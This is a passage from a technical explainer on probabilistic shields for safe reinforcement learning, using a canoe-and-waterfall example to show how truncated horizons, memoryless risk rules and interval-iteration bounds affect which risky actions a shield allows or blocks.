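A shield doesn't need the exact eventual risk to block an action, though. A horizon of k steps is long enough if, for every action with unacceptable eventual risk, more than ε of that risk falls within those steps. A horizon of k = 5 misses action B because B's entire 50% risk comes later. A designer who knows only that B is dangerous in the long run can't tell whether a given horizon will catch it.

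In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch, but do not test, an extension of their method to random environments. They replace irrecoverable states with actions whose eventual risk is at least p, and assume that these actions have a risk of at least q within H steps. Their formula for C divides by qγ^H − p, which must be positive, so q has to be larger than p. Yet they also state that q cannot be larger than p. That is true if some action has an eventual risk of exactly p, since its risk within H steps can't be higher. The formula can therefore work only if there is a gap between the risks of good and bad actions. For instance, a large enough penalty could separate them if every action had an eventual risk either below 10% or above 50%, and most of the higher risk arrived quickly. Such a gap is unlikely in an environment with many intermediate levels of risk.

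Even a violation that is bound to happen may have no maximum delay. Suppose the original river, without the side channel, has a dam at distance 20 instead of a bank. A canoe that reaches the dam has to turn back, so it eventually goes over the waterfall with probability one. From distance 5, a canoeist who only paddles lasts 175 steps on average, but a run of lucky strokes can make the trip longer than any fixed limit, so no H satisfies the condition.

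A shield can detect a trap whose average delay is longer than its horizon if enough of the risk falls within the horizon. Suppose one decision leads to a violation exactly 50 steps later, while another exposes the agent to a 2% chance of a violation at every step, so that the average delay is also 50 steps. Over ten steps, the risk is zero for the first decision and 18% for the second. A shield with k = 10 and a threshold of 5% therefore blocks only the second. If the chance were 0.1% per step, the ten-step risk would be about 1% and the shield would allow that decision too, although a violation would still be certain eventually.

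### What causes the delay

How long the delay lasts depends on what traps the agent. Four common causes call for different measurements:

| Cause | Point of no return | Delay that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | The last moment when full braking would have worked | Stopping time |
| A resource running out | The last moment when the agent could still reach a new supply | Time until the resource runs out |
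| Encirclement | The closing of the last way out | Time the agent can stay away from its pursuers |
| Irreversible commitment | The commitment itself | Time until its result |

Momentum is the easiest case, because a vehicle's top speed and brakes limit the delay. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow by 5 metres per second every second needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. If the shield acts every tenth of a second, stopping takes 40 steps, and a horizon of 10 steps covers only one second. The stopping time doubles if the car's speed doubles or if a wet road halves the braking force.

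A dwindling resource can produce a much longer delay. Könighofer and colleagues mention a drone that must not drain its battery before reaching its destination. Suppose a drone has enough charge for 60 steps and flies straight away from its only charger. After 30 steps, it has just enough charge to return. If it flies one step further, it is 31 steps from the charger with charge for 29. The battery will run out 30 steps after the decision to take that extra step, so a shield with a horizon of 29 computes zero risk for it. Doubling the battery's capacity would double the delay, so the shield would need a longer horizon.

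Other resources recover quickly. In the Atari game Assault, firing too often overheats the player's gun and costs a life. Giacobbe and colleagues point out that the player can avoid this even in the frame just before overheating by not firing, so one step of lookahead is enough. The horizon needed depends on how long the agent takes to recover, which may have little to do with how fast it uses the resource up.

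When ghosts encircle the player, the delay before capture depends on the layout. If two ghosts enter opposite ends of a corridor with 30 squares between them, and each moves one square per step towards the other, they meet after 15 steps. The player can survive until then by staying near the middle. A ten-step horizon would therefore miss the trap when the ghosts enter. Jansen and colleagues blamed a horizon of that length when ghosts surrounded their player. If the ghosts sometimes turn back, capture is less certain and the delay has no fixed limit. A maze with loops may let the player keep running for much longer than any single corridor would.

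The delay between an irreversible commitment and the violation it causes has no comparable limit. It depends on the process the agent has started, and need not depend on the agent's speed or the size of its surroundings. In the crossroads environment of Brorholt and colleagues, the agent chooses between two roads and then has to follow its choice for 100 steps. In the Atari game Bowling, Giacobbe and colleagues count missing every pin as a violation, and the throw that causes the miss happens hundreds of frames earlier. A shield that looked ten frames ahead would compute a risk of zero for every throw, including those that would miss every pin.

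## How can an agent drift into danger when every step was approved?

A delayed trap depends on a single bad decision, but danger can also build up through many small decisions. In this slow drift, each step raises the eventual risk a little, and the shield approves every step because none looks bad enough to block.

Two faults in a shield can let an agent drift into danger through approved steps. One is truncation, where the shield looks too few steps ahead to detect the rising risk. The other is a lack of memory, where the shield calculates each action's risk correctly but ignores the risks the agent has already taken. A longer horizon can correct the first fault but not the second.

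### Ten approved moves towards the waterfall

Suppose the canoe starts at distance 15, where its eventual risk is 25%. The shield has a horizon of k = 6 and a threshold of ε = 5%, and the agent drifts whenever the shield lets it, because drifting earns reward.

| Drift | Computed risk | Shield's decision | Eventual risk after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 14 | 0% | Allow | 30% |
| 10 to 9 | 0% | Allow | 55% |
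| 7 to 6 | 0% | Allow | 70% |
| 6 to 5 | 3.1% | Allow | 75% |
| 5 to 4 | 6.3% | Block | 80% |

Every drift adds five percentage points to the eventual risk. The shield computes a risk of zero for the first nine, because a canoe at distance 6 or more can't reach the edge in the five steps left after the move. The shield first blocks a drift at distance 5, when the eventual risk is already 75%.

Blocking drifting at distance 5 doesn't bring the canoe back to safety either. The agent has to paddle there, and half the strokes take it to distance 6, where the shield allows drifting again and the agent drifts back. The other half take it to distance 4, where neither action meets the threshold and the fallback permits only paddling. From then on, the canoe never gets further from the edge than distance 6. It can't reach the bank, so it goes over the waterfall with probability one, on average 45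 steps after leaving distance 15.

With k = 20, the shield first blocks drifting at distance 9. The average trip then lasts 105 steps but ends the same way. With k = 200, the shield blocks drifting everywhere, so the agent only paddles, and the risk from distance 15 falls to 25%, the lowest any policy can achieve. The original shield failed because its horizon was truncated, but a moderately longer horizon would only have postponed the accident.

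### A relative rule can loosen near the edge

As the canoe approaches the waterfall, its safest action gets riskier too, so the relative rule's comparison becomes easier to pass. With k = 6, the risks are as follows:

| Distance | Paddle | Drift | Paddle's risk ÷ drift's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 6.3% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 21.9% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 45.3% | 68.8% | 0.66 |
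| 1 | 68.8% | 100% | 0.69 |

The rule allows drifting when δ is at most the ratio in the last column. With δ = 0.55, it blocks drifting at distances 6 and 5 but allows it at distance 4 and below, including the last move over the edge. Once the safest action's risk reaches δ, the rule can't block any action, because no risk exceeds 100%.

Removing the limit on the horizon doesn't fix this problem. With eventual risks and δ = 0.9, the rule blocks drifting at distance 12 or more and allows it at distance 11 or less. The shield would need to compare the agent's current position with its starting point, which it doesn't record.

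Jansen and colleagues let δ vary with the lowest risk in each state, so a designer could make the rule stricter where every option is bad. But in their experiments, the shield also lowered δ to permit more actions when the agent's progress stalled, and restored it when progress resumed. An agent may have stalled because the shield was keeping it away from danger.

### A 10% risk, approved four times

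Könighofer and colleagues give an example that doesn't involve truncation. An agent passes through four states in a row. In each one it can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which causes a violation with probability 10% and otherwise moves the agent on. To be safe, the agent's total risk over the four steps must be at most 10%. A policy that takes B once and A the other three times has a risk of exactly 10%, so it meets the requirement.

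In the first state, the shield computes a risk of 10% for B, because it assumes that the agent will take A from then on. It therefore allows B. If the agent survives, the shield makes the same calculation in the second state and allows B again. An agent that takes B all four times has a total risk of

1 − 0.9⁴ = 34.4%.

The computed risk of B is 10% at every horizon of one step or more, so changing k makes no difference. Each calculation is correct about what the agent could still achieve, but it assumes a safe action that the agent never takes.

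Könighofer and colleagues consider three ways to treat B in the second state:

1. Allow it, since the agent can still meet the requirement from here by taking A afterwards.
2. Allow it only if the agent didn't take B in the first state.
3. Never allow it.

They choose to allow B, and acknowledge that the agent may then take it every time and break the requirement. They object that the history-dependent rule tends to be conservative and hard to compute, and that it penalizes the agent for past risks even when nothing went wrong. Banning B works in this example, but in general such a ban can leave an agent with no permitted action even though safe policies exist.

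The choice depends on what the 10% limit is for. If 1,000 agents go through the four states and always take B, about 344 fail. Under the history-dependent rule, about 100 fail in the first state and the 900 survivors must then take A. For each survivor, the earlier danger is over, and taking B now carries the same 10% risk as before. But an operator who has promised to lose no more than a tenth of the fleet must also count the agents already lost.

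Jansen and colleagues prove that their shield doesn't change the lowest achievable risk from any state, because it never removes the safest action. This result fits the first of these views, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will take the safest action. They also warn that a sequence of bad choices may still cause a violation with high probability.

### How approved risks add up

If the model is correct and some action always meets the threshold, no approved action has more than an ε chance of causing an immediate violation. The risk over T decisions is then at most

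1 − (1 − ε)^T.

With ε = 5%, this limit is 40% after 10 decisions and 99.4% after 100. To guarantee a total risk of at most 5% over 100 decisions in this way, a designer would need a threshold of about 0.05% per decision, which might block nearly as much as an absolute shield.

The true total can be far lower than the formula's limit, because successive windows may count the same danger. Suppose an unavoidable gust five steps away has a 5% chance of destroying a drone. The shield counts that risk in each of the next five decisions, so the formula gives a limit of 23%, but there is only one gust and the total risk is 5%. In Könighofer and colleagues' example, each use of B is a new danger, so the total reaches the limit.

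A more exact method measures how much each action raises the lowest achievable eventual risk. An action that raises it from 25% to 30% adds five percentage points. A policy's total risk is the lowest achievable risk at the start, plus the sum of these increases over a run, averaged across runs.

This lets us follow the canoe under a shield with no truncation. Suppose the shield uses eventual risk and a threshold of 30%. At distance 15, drifting has a risk of exactly 30%, so the shield allows it. At distance 14, drifting would have a risk of 35%, so the agent has to paddle. At distance 13 or less, no action meets the threshold, and the fallback again permits only paddling.

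An agent that drifts whenever the shield allows it will drift from 15 to 14, paddle until it gets back to 15, and drift again. It never reaches the bank and eventually goes over the waterfall with probability one. On average it makes 15 approved drifts, each adding five points of risk, which together raise the initial 25% to 100%. The shield calculated every risk correctly and, outside fallback, never approved an action above 30%, but it didn't count the earlier drifts.

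Brorholt and colleagues leave past risk out of their shield to keep it tractable. Because the shield has no memory, one calculation for each state is enough, however the agent got there.

### Why a shield can't be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues study how to limit the risk of a whole run. They use eventual risk and a known model throughout, so neither truncation nor model error can explain their results. Their shields are post-shields that can also use the history of the current run.

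One example has three stages. At the first two, the agent chooses between an action with a 10% chance of immediate failure and one with none. At the third, a 10% risk is unavoidable. If the overall limit is 20%, the agent can take one risky action, for a total risk of 19%, but not two, which would bring the total to 27.1%. At both stages, the risky action has an eventual risk of 19% and the safe one has 10%, so a relative rule with δ = 0.5 allows the risky action both times. The right decision at the second stage depends on what the agent did at the first, which a memoryless rule can't take into account.

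The relative rule can also fail in a single decision. For every δ and every limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct a model in which the rule allows an action that makes the limit impossible to meet. With δ = 0.5 and a limit of 10%, the safest action might have a risk of 10% and another a risk of 14%. The rule permits both, even though the second exceeds the limit. In a second model, the rule blocks a policy even though every policy stays within the limit.

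Memory does not completely solve the problem. Ideally, a shield would keep every agent within the limit and never interfere with an agent that already meets it. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can do both in every model.

The proof needs only two places where the agent might end up. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each room offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the agent's risk of dying must not exceed 50%. The agent stays within the limit if it would take the fatal action in only one of the rooms, but it is certain to die if it would take it in both.

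The coin sends the agent to room 1, and it chooses the fatal action. If the shield blocks this action, it interferes with an agent that would have behaved safely in room 2. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the fatal action in room 2, or agents that choose the fatal action in both rooms will die every time. But blocking it there interferes with an agent that would have behaved safely in room 1. This problem arises because the limit covers both outcomes of the toss, but the shield observes only one.

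The same argument works for any limit strictly between 0 and 100%, after a small change to the model. But an absolute shield, like those of Alshiekh and colleagues, sets the limit at zero. It can be safe without interfering with any safe agent, because any chance of reaching an unsafe state breaks that limit, whatever the agent would have done elsewhere.

### Assumptions about the paths not taken

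To enforce an overall limit, a shield needs an assumption about what the agent would have done if chance had gone differently. Heck and colleagues define an "optimistic" shield, based on the safest possible behaviour on those other paths, and a "pessimistic" one, based on the most dangerous.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent chooses to take, weighting each addition by the probability that the agent gets that far. The total may not exceed the difference between the limit and the lowest achievable risk, which in the three-stage example is 20% − 10% = 10 percentage points. The first risky action adds 9 points, so the shield accepts it. The second would also add 9, but the agent has only a 90% chance of reaching the second stage, so it counts as 8.1. That would bring the total to 17.1 points, so the shield blocks the second action.

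The pessimistic shield starts from the highest possible risk, 27.1%, and allows a risky action only after safe actions have lowered that figure by at least 7.1 points, to 20% or less. If the agent proposes the risky action at the first stage, the shield substitutes the safe one. This lowers the risk by 8.1 points, enough for the shield to allow a risky action at the second stage. Both shields end with a total risk of 19%, but they allow the risk at different stages.

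The optimistic shield counts the fatal action in either room as a 50% risk, which is exactly the limit, so it accepts the action in both rooms and the agent is certain to die. The pessimistic shield blocks the action in both rooms, which reduces the risk to zero even though the limit allows 50%. In general, the optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but it can let other policies exceed it. The pessimistic shield always enforces the limit, but it may block policies that already meet it.

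A better compromise is to allow the fatal action in room 1 and block it in room 2, or the reverse. The total risk is then at most 50%, and the shield can't permit anything more without exceeding the limit. Heck and colleagues call such a shield "saturated". A model usually has many saturated shields, and choosing one means deciding which agents to favour. Heck and colleagues prove that at least one always exists, but the general proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no method for finding one.

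### Building a safe shield from experience

The practical method approaches a saturated shield one permission at a time. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the agent's past choices and considers allowing each one, together with the history that led to it. For each candidate, it calculates the risk of the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield would permit, and keeps the permission only if that risk stays within the limit.

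Which actions the shield accepts depends on their order in the log. If the fatal action in room 1 comes first, the shield accepts it and later rejects the one in room 2. Permissions that barely help the agent can use up the allowance in the same way, leaving none for more useful ones.

Heck and colleagues also describe an online version, which needs no initial log. It blocks a new choice the first time the agent proposes it, checks the choice after the episode, and may allow it from the next episode onwards. The shield must wait until the episode ends because immediate updates could each be safe alone but fatal in combination. An agent in room 1 would get permission for the fatal action there, and an agent that started with the same shield but was sent to room 2 would get permission for the fatal action in that room. An agent that always proposed the fatal action would therefore die in whichever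 room it was sent to.

A shield can be safe without tracking the history if the designer checks all its permissions together. In the four-state example of Könighofer and colleagues, a shield could allow B in the first state and forbid it in the other three. The total risk could then not exceed 10%, and the shield would need only the current state as input. However, an agent that took A in the first state could not use B later, even though the risk would stay within the limit. Heck and colleagues include a memoryless version of their method, which similarly gives up some permissible choices to avoid tracking the history.

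### What the experiments found

Heck and colleagues compared these shields in the corridor, power-management and drone problems. They used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random, each with three risk limits. These are some of their results for the greedy agent with a 20% limit. In each cell, the first figure is the risk and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield accepted.

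| Problem | No shield | Safest actions only | Additive rule | Built from logs | Built from logs, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 97% | 12.5%, 74% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 9.7%, 91% | 15.5%, 92% |
| Smaller drone problem | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 20.0%, 66% | 5.4%, 24% |
| Larger drone problem | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 20.0%, 74% | 0%, 16% |

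The additive rule, which compares risks by their difference, exceeded the limit in two of these four cases and in 12 of the 36 combinations of problem, agent and limit. It often behaved either as if there were no shield or like a shield that allowed only the safest actions. The shields built from logs never exceeded the limit, as the theory guarantees, and usually allowed many actions besides the safest ones.

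In the larger drone problem, though, the additive rule happened to stay within the limit while allowing more choices than the safe alternatives. A local rule may work well for a particular agent, but the designer can't know this from the rule alone.

The pessimistic shield was almost as restrictive as permitting only the safest actions. The optimistic shield allowed nearly everything and exceeded the limit in about half the combinations. For the random agent in the corridor, it allowed every choice, so the risk was the same as with no shield.

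Some of the optimistic shield's results make it look safer than it was. In the power problem, it accepted every choice the greedy agent made, yet the agent's reported risk was about 16% with the shield and 47.9% without it. The difference probably comes from how risk was measured. Heck and colleagues estimated the risks for the optimistic and online shields from simulated episodes of 50 steps, while the figure for the unshielded agent has no time limit. Ending the episodes early can introduce a truncation error into the risk estimate even if the shield itself has no such error.

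In the smaller drone problem, the shield with memory accepted 66% of the greedy agent's choices, compared with 24% for the memoryless version. In power management, the memoryless version accepted slightly more. The memoryless version can apply a permission every time the agent visits a state, whereas a history-dependent permission applies only when the agent repeats the same history. A random agent seldom does, which may be why its logs added nothing to the permitted choices in the smaller drone problem.

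The extra computation was modest at this scale. Even the slowest shield, the online one, handled about 700 decisions per second in the smaller drone problem, compared with 2,700 for the simplest shield. The online shield's computing time depends on the length of the history rather than the horizon, so its speed fell from about 2,200 decisions per second to 300 as episodes grew from 10 steps to 200. Memory overhead stayed below 500 megabytes in the main tests. In most tests with a 20% limit, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after about 40,000 construction steps.

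All these guarantees apply to a known model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its shield is sound for an unknown environment if the learned ranges contain the true probabilities. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes known safety dynamics and gets a strict guarantee by adding information to the state. Shields that carry a risk budget use the same approach.

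### Telling truncation from a lack of memory

A designer who finds too many violations can test for the two causes in turn. The designer first lengthens k, keeping the threshold and the agent's policy fixed, until the computed risks barely change. If the model is small enough, the shield can use the eventual risk directly instead. If the violations remain, the designer can add a risk budget that shrinks by the extra risk the agent has already taken.

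| Shield | After lengthening k alone | After adding a budget alone |
|---|---|---|
| Four-state example, 10% threshold | Still 34.4% | At most 10% |
| Canoe from 15, k = 6, ε = 5% | Falls from 100% to 25% | At least 70% |
| Canoe from 15, eventual risk, ε = 30% | Nothing left to lengthen, still 100% | 30% if the agent drifts at once |

The four-state example needs a budget, but a budget alone wouldn't fix the canoe with k = 6, which needs a longer horizon. If the budget used six-step risks, the canoe's first nine drifts would use none of it, and the agent could still reach distance 6, where the eventual risk is 70%. It therefore makes sense to lengthen k first. In the last row, the budget is 5 percentage points, the difference between the 30% limit and the 25% risk that the canoeist can't avoid, and one drift from distance 15 uses all of it.

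Test runs must be long enough to include delayed accidents. Raising the canoe's horizon from 6 to 20 would reduce accidents in a 50-step test, although both shields eventually let every canoe go over. A longer horizon can also reduce violations just by blocking more actions of every kind. To check for this, the new shield can be compared with one that keeps the old horizon but uses a lower threshold, chosen so that both block about as many actions. If that shield prevents as many violations, the improvement may have come from general strictness rather than extra lookahead.

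If neither change helps, the model may be wrong, or the remaining risk may be unavoidable. From distance 15, for example, no shield can reduce the canoe's risk below 25%.

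## How wrong can the k-step risk be?

The canoe's river is simple enough that we can calculate the eventual risk and compare it with the k-step risk. In a model with thousands of states, a designer who has computed only v_k can't make that comparison. If the model is correct, v_k is never higher than the eventual risk, but it may be lower by up to 100 percentage points. A second calculation, run alongside the first, gives an upper limit on the eventual risk.

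### The error has a direction but no limit

As k grows, v_k never falls and never exceeds v_∞, so it approaches a limit L that is at most v_∞. In a finite model, L equals v_∞. To see why, take the policy that always picks the action with the lowest average L at the next state. Its risk within k steps is at most L for every k, so its eventual risk is also at most L. No policy has an eventual risk below v_∞, so L can't be below v_∞.

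With an absolute threshold, a truncated shield can therefore err only by allowing actions it should block. If an action's k-step risk exceeds the threshold, its eventual risk does too. The relative rule and the usual fallback lack this guarantee because they compare two underestimates, and one may be much further off than the other.

A useful limit on the error can't depend on k alone and has to use some other property of the model. The canoe's side channel produces an error of 100 percentage points at a horizon of eight. Making the channel one step longer produces the same error at a horizon of nine, and a long enough channel does so for any k.

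Lengthening k until the computed risk barely changes can mean stopping far too soon. Haddad and Monmege (2016) give an example in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, using a chain of 21 states. A run starts in the middle and finishes at one of the two ends, each with probability 50%. After the first move, every step has an even chance of going one state further out or all the way back to the middle. They used PRISM, a widely used model checker, to compute the probability of reaching one particular end. When set to stop once no value changed by more than 0.001 in a round, PRISM ran for 10 rounds and returned about 0.1%. With a test based on relative change, it ran for 780 rounds and returned 19.8%. In both cases, PRISM reported that the calculation had converged.

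Other programs have the same weakness. *Interval Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* reports that on a 41-state example of this kind, where the correct answer was again 50%, PRISM returned about 19.4% and another model checker, MRMC, returned zero.

### An upper bound from a certified safe set

The k-step risk is too low because it assigns zero to every state that is not yet unsafe when the steps run out. The remedy is to find which of these states are permanently safe and assign 1 only to the rest, since assigning 1 to all of them would be too pessimistic.

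The certified safe set, C, contains the states from which the agent can avoid unsafe states forever with certainty. The backward search that Könighofer and colleagues described for absolute shields finds C by removing every state from which a violation is possible whatever the agent does. On the canoe's river, the first round removes distance 1, since both actions there might lead over the edge. The second removes distance 2, and so on up to distance 19. Only the bank remains, so C = {20}.

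The search depends on which transitions are possible but not on how likely they are. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) describes preparatory steps of this kind, which use only the model's graph.

The upper bound u_k then comes from the same recursion with a different starting point:

u_0(s) = 0 if s is in C, and 1 otherwise,

u_k(s) = min_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) · u_{k−1}(s′),

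where states in C keep the value 0 and unsafe states keep the value 1. The proof that u_k is never below v_∞ takes two lines:

1. u_0 ≥ v_∞ everywhere, because v_∞ is 0 in C and at most 1 elsewhere.
2. If u_{k−1} ≥ v_∞ everywhere, then u_k(s) = min_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) · u_{k−1}(s′) ≥ min_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v_∞(s′) = v_∞(s).

Haddad and Monmege call the two-sided method interval iteration, and prove that u_k has a meaning of its own. It is the probability that the agent has not reached C within k steps, under the policy that makes this probability as low as possible. From distance 5, the canoe needs at least 15 steps to reach the bank, so u_k stays at 100% until k = 15 and then falls slowly:

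| Horizon k | Lower bound v_k | Upper bound u_k |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9% | 100% |
| 20 | 26.3% | 99.96% |
| 50 | 48.0% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 61.7% | 87.9% |
| 200 | 71.2% | 78.8% |
| 400 | 74.7% | 75.3% |

After 20 steps, the designer knows only that the eventual risk is between 26.3% and 99.96%. Reporting both bounds makes this uncertainty clear, whereas the lower figure alone could be mistaken for the eventual risk.

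### How fast the bounds close

On this river, the gap between the bounds is the probability that a canoeist who only paddles is still on the water after k steps. This probability is a sum of terms, each of which shrinks by its own factor at every step. The slowest-shrinking term is multiplied by cos(π/20), or about 0.988, at each step, so in the long run the gap halves about every 56 steps.

Haddad and Monmege also prove a general upper bound on the gap. Let η be the smallest positive probability in the model, and let I be a number of steps within which every policy has some chance of reaching either C or an unsafe state. After n × I steps, the gap is at most (1 − η^I)^n. For the canoe, η is ½ and I is 19, because an agent that drifts from distance 19 takes 19 steps to reach the edge. The formula guarantees a gap below one percentage point at every distance after about 46 million steps, but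 the actual gap is that small after about 390. The formula proves that the method always finishes, but a designer would do better to run the two recursions and compute the gap directly.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses interval iteration in a working shield because a safety guarantee needs an upper bound and ordinary iteration gives only a lower one. In every state, the shield also needs at least one action that does not raise the bound on average. Each upper bound u_k meets this requirement because u_{k+1} is never higher than u_k. The largest test was a Pac-Man maze with more than 100,000 states, with the coins left out of the model.

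Some models remain slow to converge. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gives a small example with a true probability of 75%. PRISM and another program, Storm, both returned 72.48% when set to stop once changes fell below one in a million. Interval iteration got the right answer but took roughly 300,000 rounds.

Their alternative makes a better guess about the runs that are still undecided after k steps. For a fixed policy,

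eventual risk = risk within k steps + probability of being undecided × average risk of the undecided states.

Interval iteration starts with limits of 0 and 1 on the last factor. Quatmann and Katoen tighten these limits using the runs that have already finished. For each undecided state, they calculate what share of the runs that finish within k steps end at the target. The lowest and highest of these shares are valid limits for all the undecided states.

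In one of Quatmann and Katoen's examples, only 0.004% of runs from the starting state finish within three steps, but three quarters of those reach the target. The same share of early finishers reaches the target from the other two undecided states, so the limits meet and the method returns exactly 75% after three rounds. The method helps much less in the canoe example, because nearly all runs that finish early from distance 1 go over the waterfall and nearly all those from distance 19 end at the bank. With k = 200, the range from distance 5 narrows only from 71.2–78.8% to 71.5–78.5%. Across 130 test cases, Quatmann and Katoen report an average speed-up of about 20% over interval iteration.

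### What happens if the safe set is wrong

If C leaves out a safe state, u_k is still a valid upper bound but may never come down to v_∞. Suppose the river has an eddy at distance 12 where the canoe can wait forever, so the true risk there is zero. If the designer leaves the eddy out of C, its upper bound starts at 1, and waiting doesn't lower it because the canoe stays in the same state. The bound falls only because the canoeist could paddle to the bank instead, and it settles at 40%. The lower bound stays at zero, so increasing k further doesn't close the gap.

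If C is correct, an agent can't stay outside both C and the unsafe states forever. To do so, it would need a group of states in which it could circulate without risk, and those states would belong to C. The probability of being undecided therefore shrinks to zero under every policy. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) makes the same distinction. The two sequences in interval iteration converge in any MDP, but they are guaranteed to reach the same limit only after preprocessing has dealt with such groups.

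Including an unsafe state in C is a worse mistake than leaving out a safe one. If the designer wrongly includes distance 15, the "upper bound" from distance 5 falls to 67%, below the true risk of 75%. A designer who is unsure whether a state is safe should therefore leave it out.

Doubt is likely when the agent has to learn the graph. A thousand observations without a particular transition don't prove that the transition is impossible, and one missing transition can make a dangerous state look safe forever. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the graph is known and learning only the probabilities, so their software could compute C before the agent took its first step.

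The two-sided method also works with ranges of probabilities. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) first fixes the states where the outcome is settled, then updates both bounds using the least favourable probabilities in each range. It also multiplies the upper value by a factor below 1 in every round, which a shield that needs an upper bound on risk shouldn't copy. With a factor of 0.99, the canoe's upper figure from distance 5 would fall to 49%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also assumes the worst probabilities in its definition of an upper bound, but includes no such factor.

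Both bounds are harder to compute when states are continuous, as with positions and speeds. Grover, Křetínský and colleagues (2020), in *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes*, show how to do it if the user supplies a limit on how sharply the risk can change between nearby states. For the bounds to meet, the user must also supply a set of states from which the target can't be reached, and every policy must eventually end up in that set or at the target. Checking this last condition is impossible in general. Without it, the upper bound is still correct but may stay above the true value.

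### A wrong number can still give the right decision

A shield uses the k-step risk only to allow or block actions, so an error in that risk matters only if it changes which actions are allowed.

In a finite MDP with an absolute threshold ε, there is a finite horizon at which the shield allows exactly the actions whose eventual risk is at most ε. If an action's eventual risk is at most ε, its k-step risk is too, so the shield allows it at every horizon. If its eventual risk is above ε, its k-step risk rises towards that value as k grows, so it exceeds ε after some number of steps and stays above it. There are finitely many states and actions, so the largest such number of steps is a long enough horizon for all of them.

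With ε = 30%, that horizon is 198 steps for the canoe. The 198-step risk from distance 5 is 71.1%, almost four percentage points too low, but the shield's decisions are already correct everywhere on the river.

The last action to cross the threshold is drifting from distance 14, which has an eventual risk of 35%. Moving the threshold closer to that figure makes the necessary horizon longer:

| Threshold | Horizon needed to block drifting from 14 |
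|---|---|
| 30% | 198 |
| 34% | 328 |
| 34.9% | 514 |
| 34.99% | 700 |

Each tenfold cut in the margin adds about 186 steps to the required horizon. The horizon grows slowly here because the river is short. In a model where risk builds up more slowly, blocking an action just above the threshold could require an enormous horizon, even though wrongly allowing it would exceed the designer's limit only slightly.

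The result does not extend to the fallback, which ranks actions by risk. For the aircraft that could stay in either of two hazardous regions, a fallback based on eventual risk permits both, while one based on any finite horizon permits only the safer region, which is more sensible in this case.

A designer may know that a sufficient horizon exists without knowing how long it is. The designer can use the upper bound to find out, because if an action's upper bound is already below ε, its risk will stay below ε at any longer horizon. The lower bound can't be used this way, since an action with a computed risk of zero may still lead to a trap one step beyond the horizon.

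### Allow, block or look further

The two bounds lead to a three-way rule. Write u_k(s, a) for the upper bound on an action, calculated from u_{k−1} in the same way as v_k(s, a) is from v_{k−1}. Then the shield should

- allow the action if u_k(s, a) ≤ ε,
- block it if v_k(s, a) > ε,
- increase k and check again otherwise.

The first two decisions are final, because further steps can only raise v_k and lower u_k. Looking one step further in a stored model takes one more round of each recursion, starting from the values already computed. A shield that needs a decision in only one state can stop as soon as the actions there are settled, even if the bounds are still far apart in other states.

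The canoe has 38 combinations of distance and action. With ε = 30%, the eventual risk allows 11 of them and blocks 27. The rule gets there gradually:

| Horizon k | Allow | Block | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 9 | 28 |
| 100 | 5 | 21 | 12 |
| 198 | 9 | 27 | 2 |

The last two are drifting from distance 15 and paddling from distance 14. Both have an eventual risk of exactly 30%, so the lower bound never exceeds the threshold and the upper bound never comes down to it. The rule would keep extending the horizon forever. Raising the threshold to 31% settles every action by k = 319. More generally, a designer can choose a small tolerance τ and allow an action once u_k(s, a) ≤ ε + τ. Once the gap between the bounds is at most τ, every action meets either this condition or the one for blocking.

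The tolerance should be small compared with the threshold ε. A gap of 0.1 percentage points hardly matters when ε is 30%, but it equals the threshold when ε is 0.1%. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* describes a test that stops the computation when the relative difference between the bounds is small enough, often one part in a thousand or a million, so the allowed gap scales with the risk.

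A shield may have to act before it has determined whether every action is safe. Treating undecided actions as safe gives the ordinary truncated shield, which at k = 20 allows 29 of the canoe's actions, 18 of them wrongly. Treating them as unsafe prevents those mistakes but allows only one action, paddling from distance 19. The shield then blocks the other ten acceptable actions, including every acceptable drift, and relies on its fallback everywhere else on the river.

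That fallback may not help. With k = 10, the canoe can't reach the bank in time from distance 9 or less, so drifting and paddling both have an upper bound of 100%. A fallback that ranks actions by u_k therefore permits both, and the agent drifts. Ranking by v_k would favour paddling here, but in other models it would bring back the mistakes that delayed traps cause.

Brorholt and colleagues warn that a shield which is too conservative may stop the agent from exploring, so that it never collects the data needed to relax the shield. In their setting, more data narrows the ranges of probabilities but does not shorten the path to the bank, so an action that is undecided because the horizon is too short stays undecided however much the agent learns.

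## What happened in experiments when the horizon changed?

In a study published in August 2026, Brorholt and colleagues trained the same kind of shielded agent with ten horizons, from 6 to 200 steps, in five small simulated environments. In one environment, lengthening the horizon prevented most accidents but also removed most of the reward. In another, it had no effect until the horizon reached 100 steps, when the accidents stopped. In the other three, the accident rate hardly changed.

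### Ten horizons in five environments

Brorholt and colleagues varied the horizon of their robust shield, which assumes the least favourable probabilities in the ranges learned from the agent's experience. In every run, the threshold was 5%, the fallback margin was one percentage point, and the software updated the ranges and the shield every 1,000 episodes. They repeated each run 100 times.

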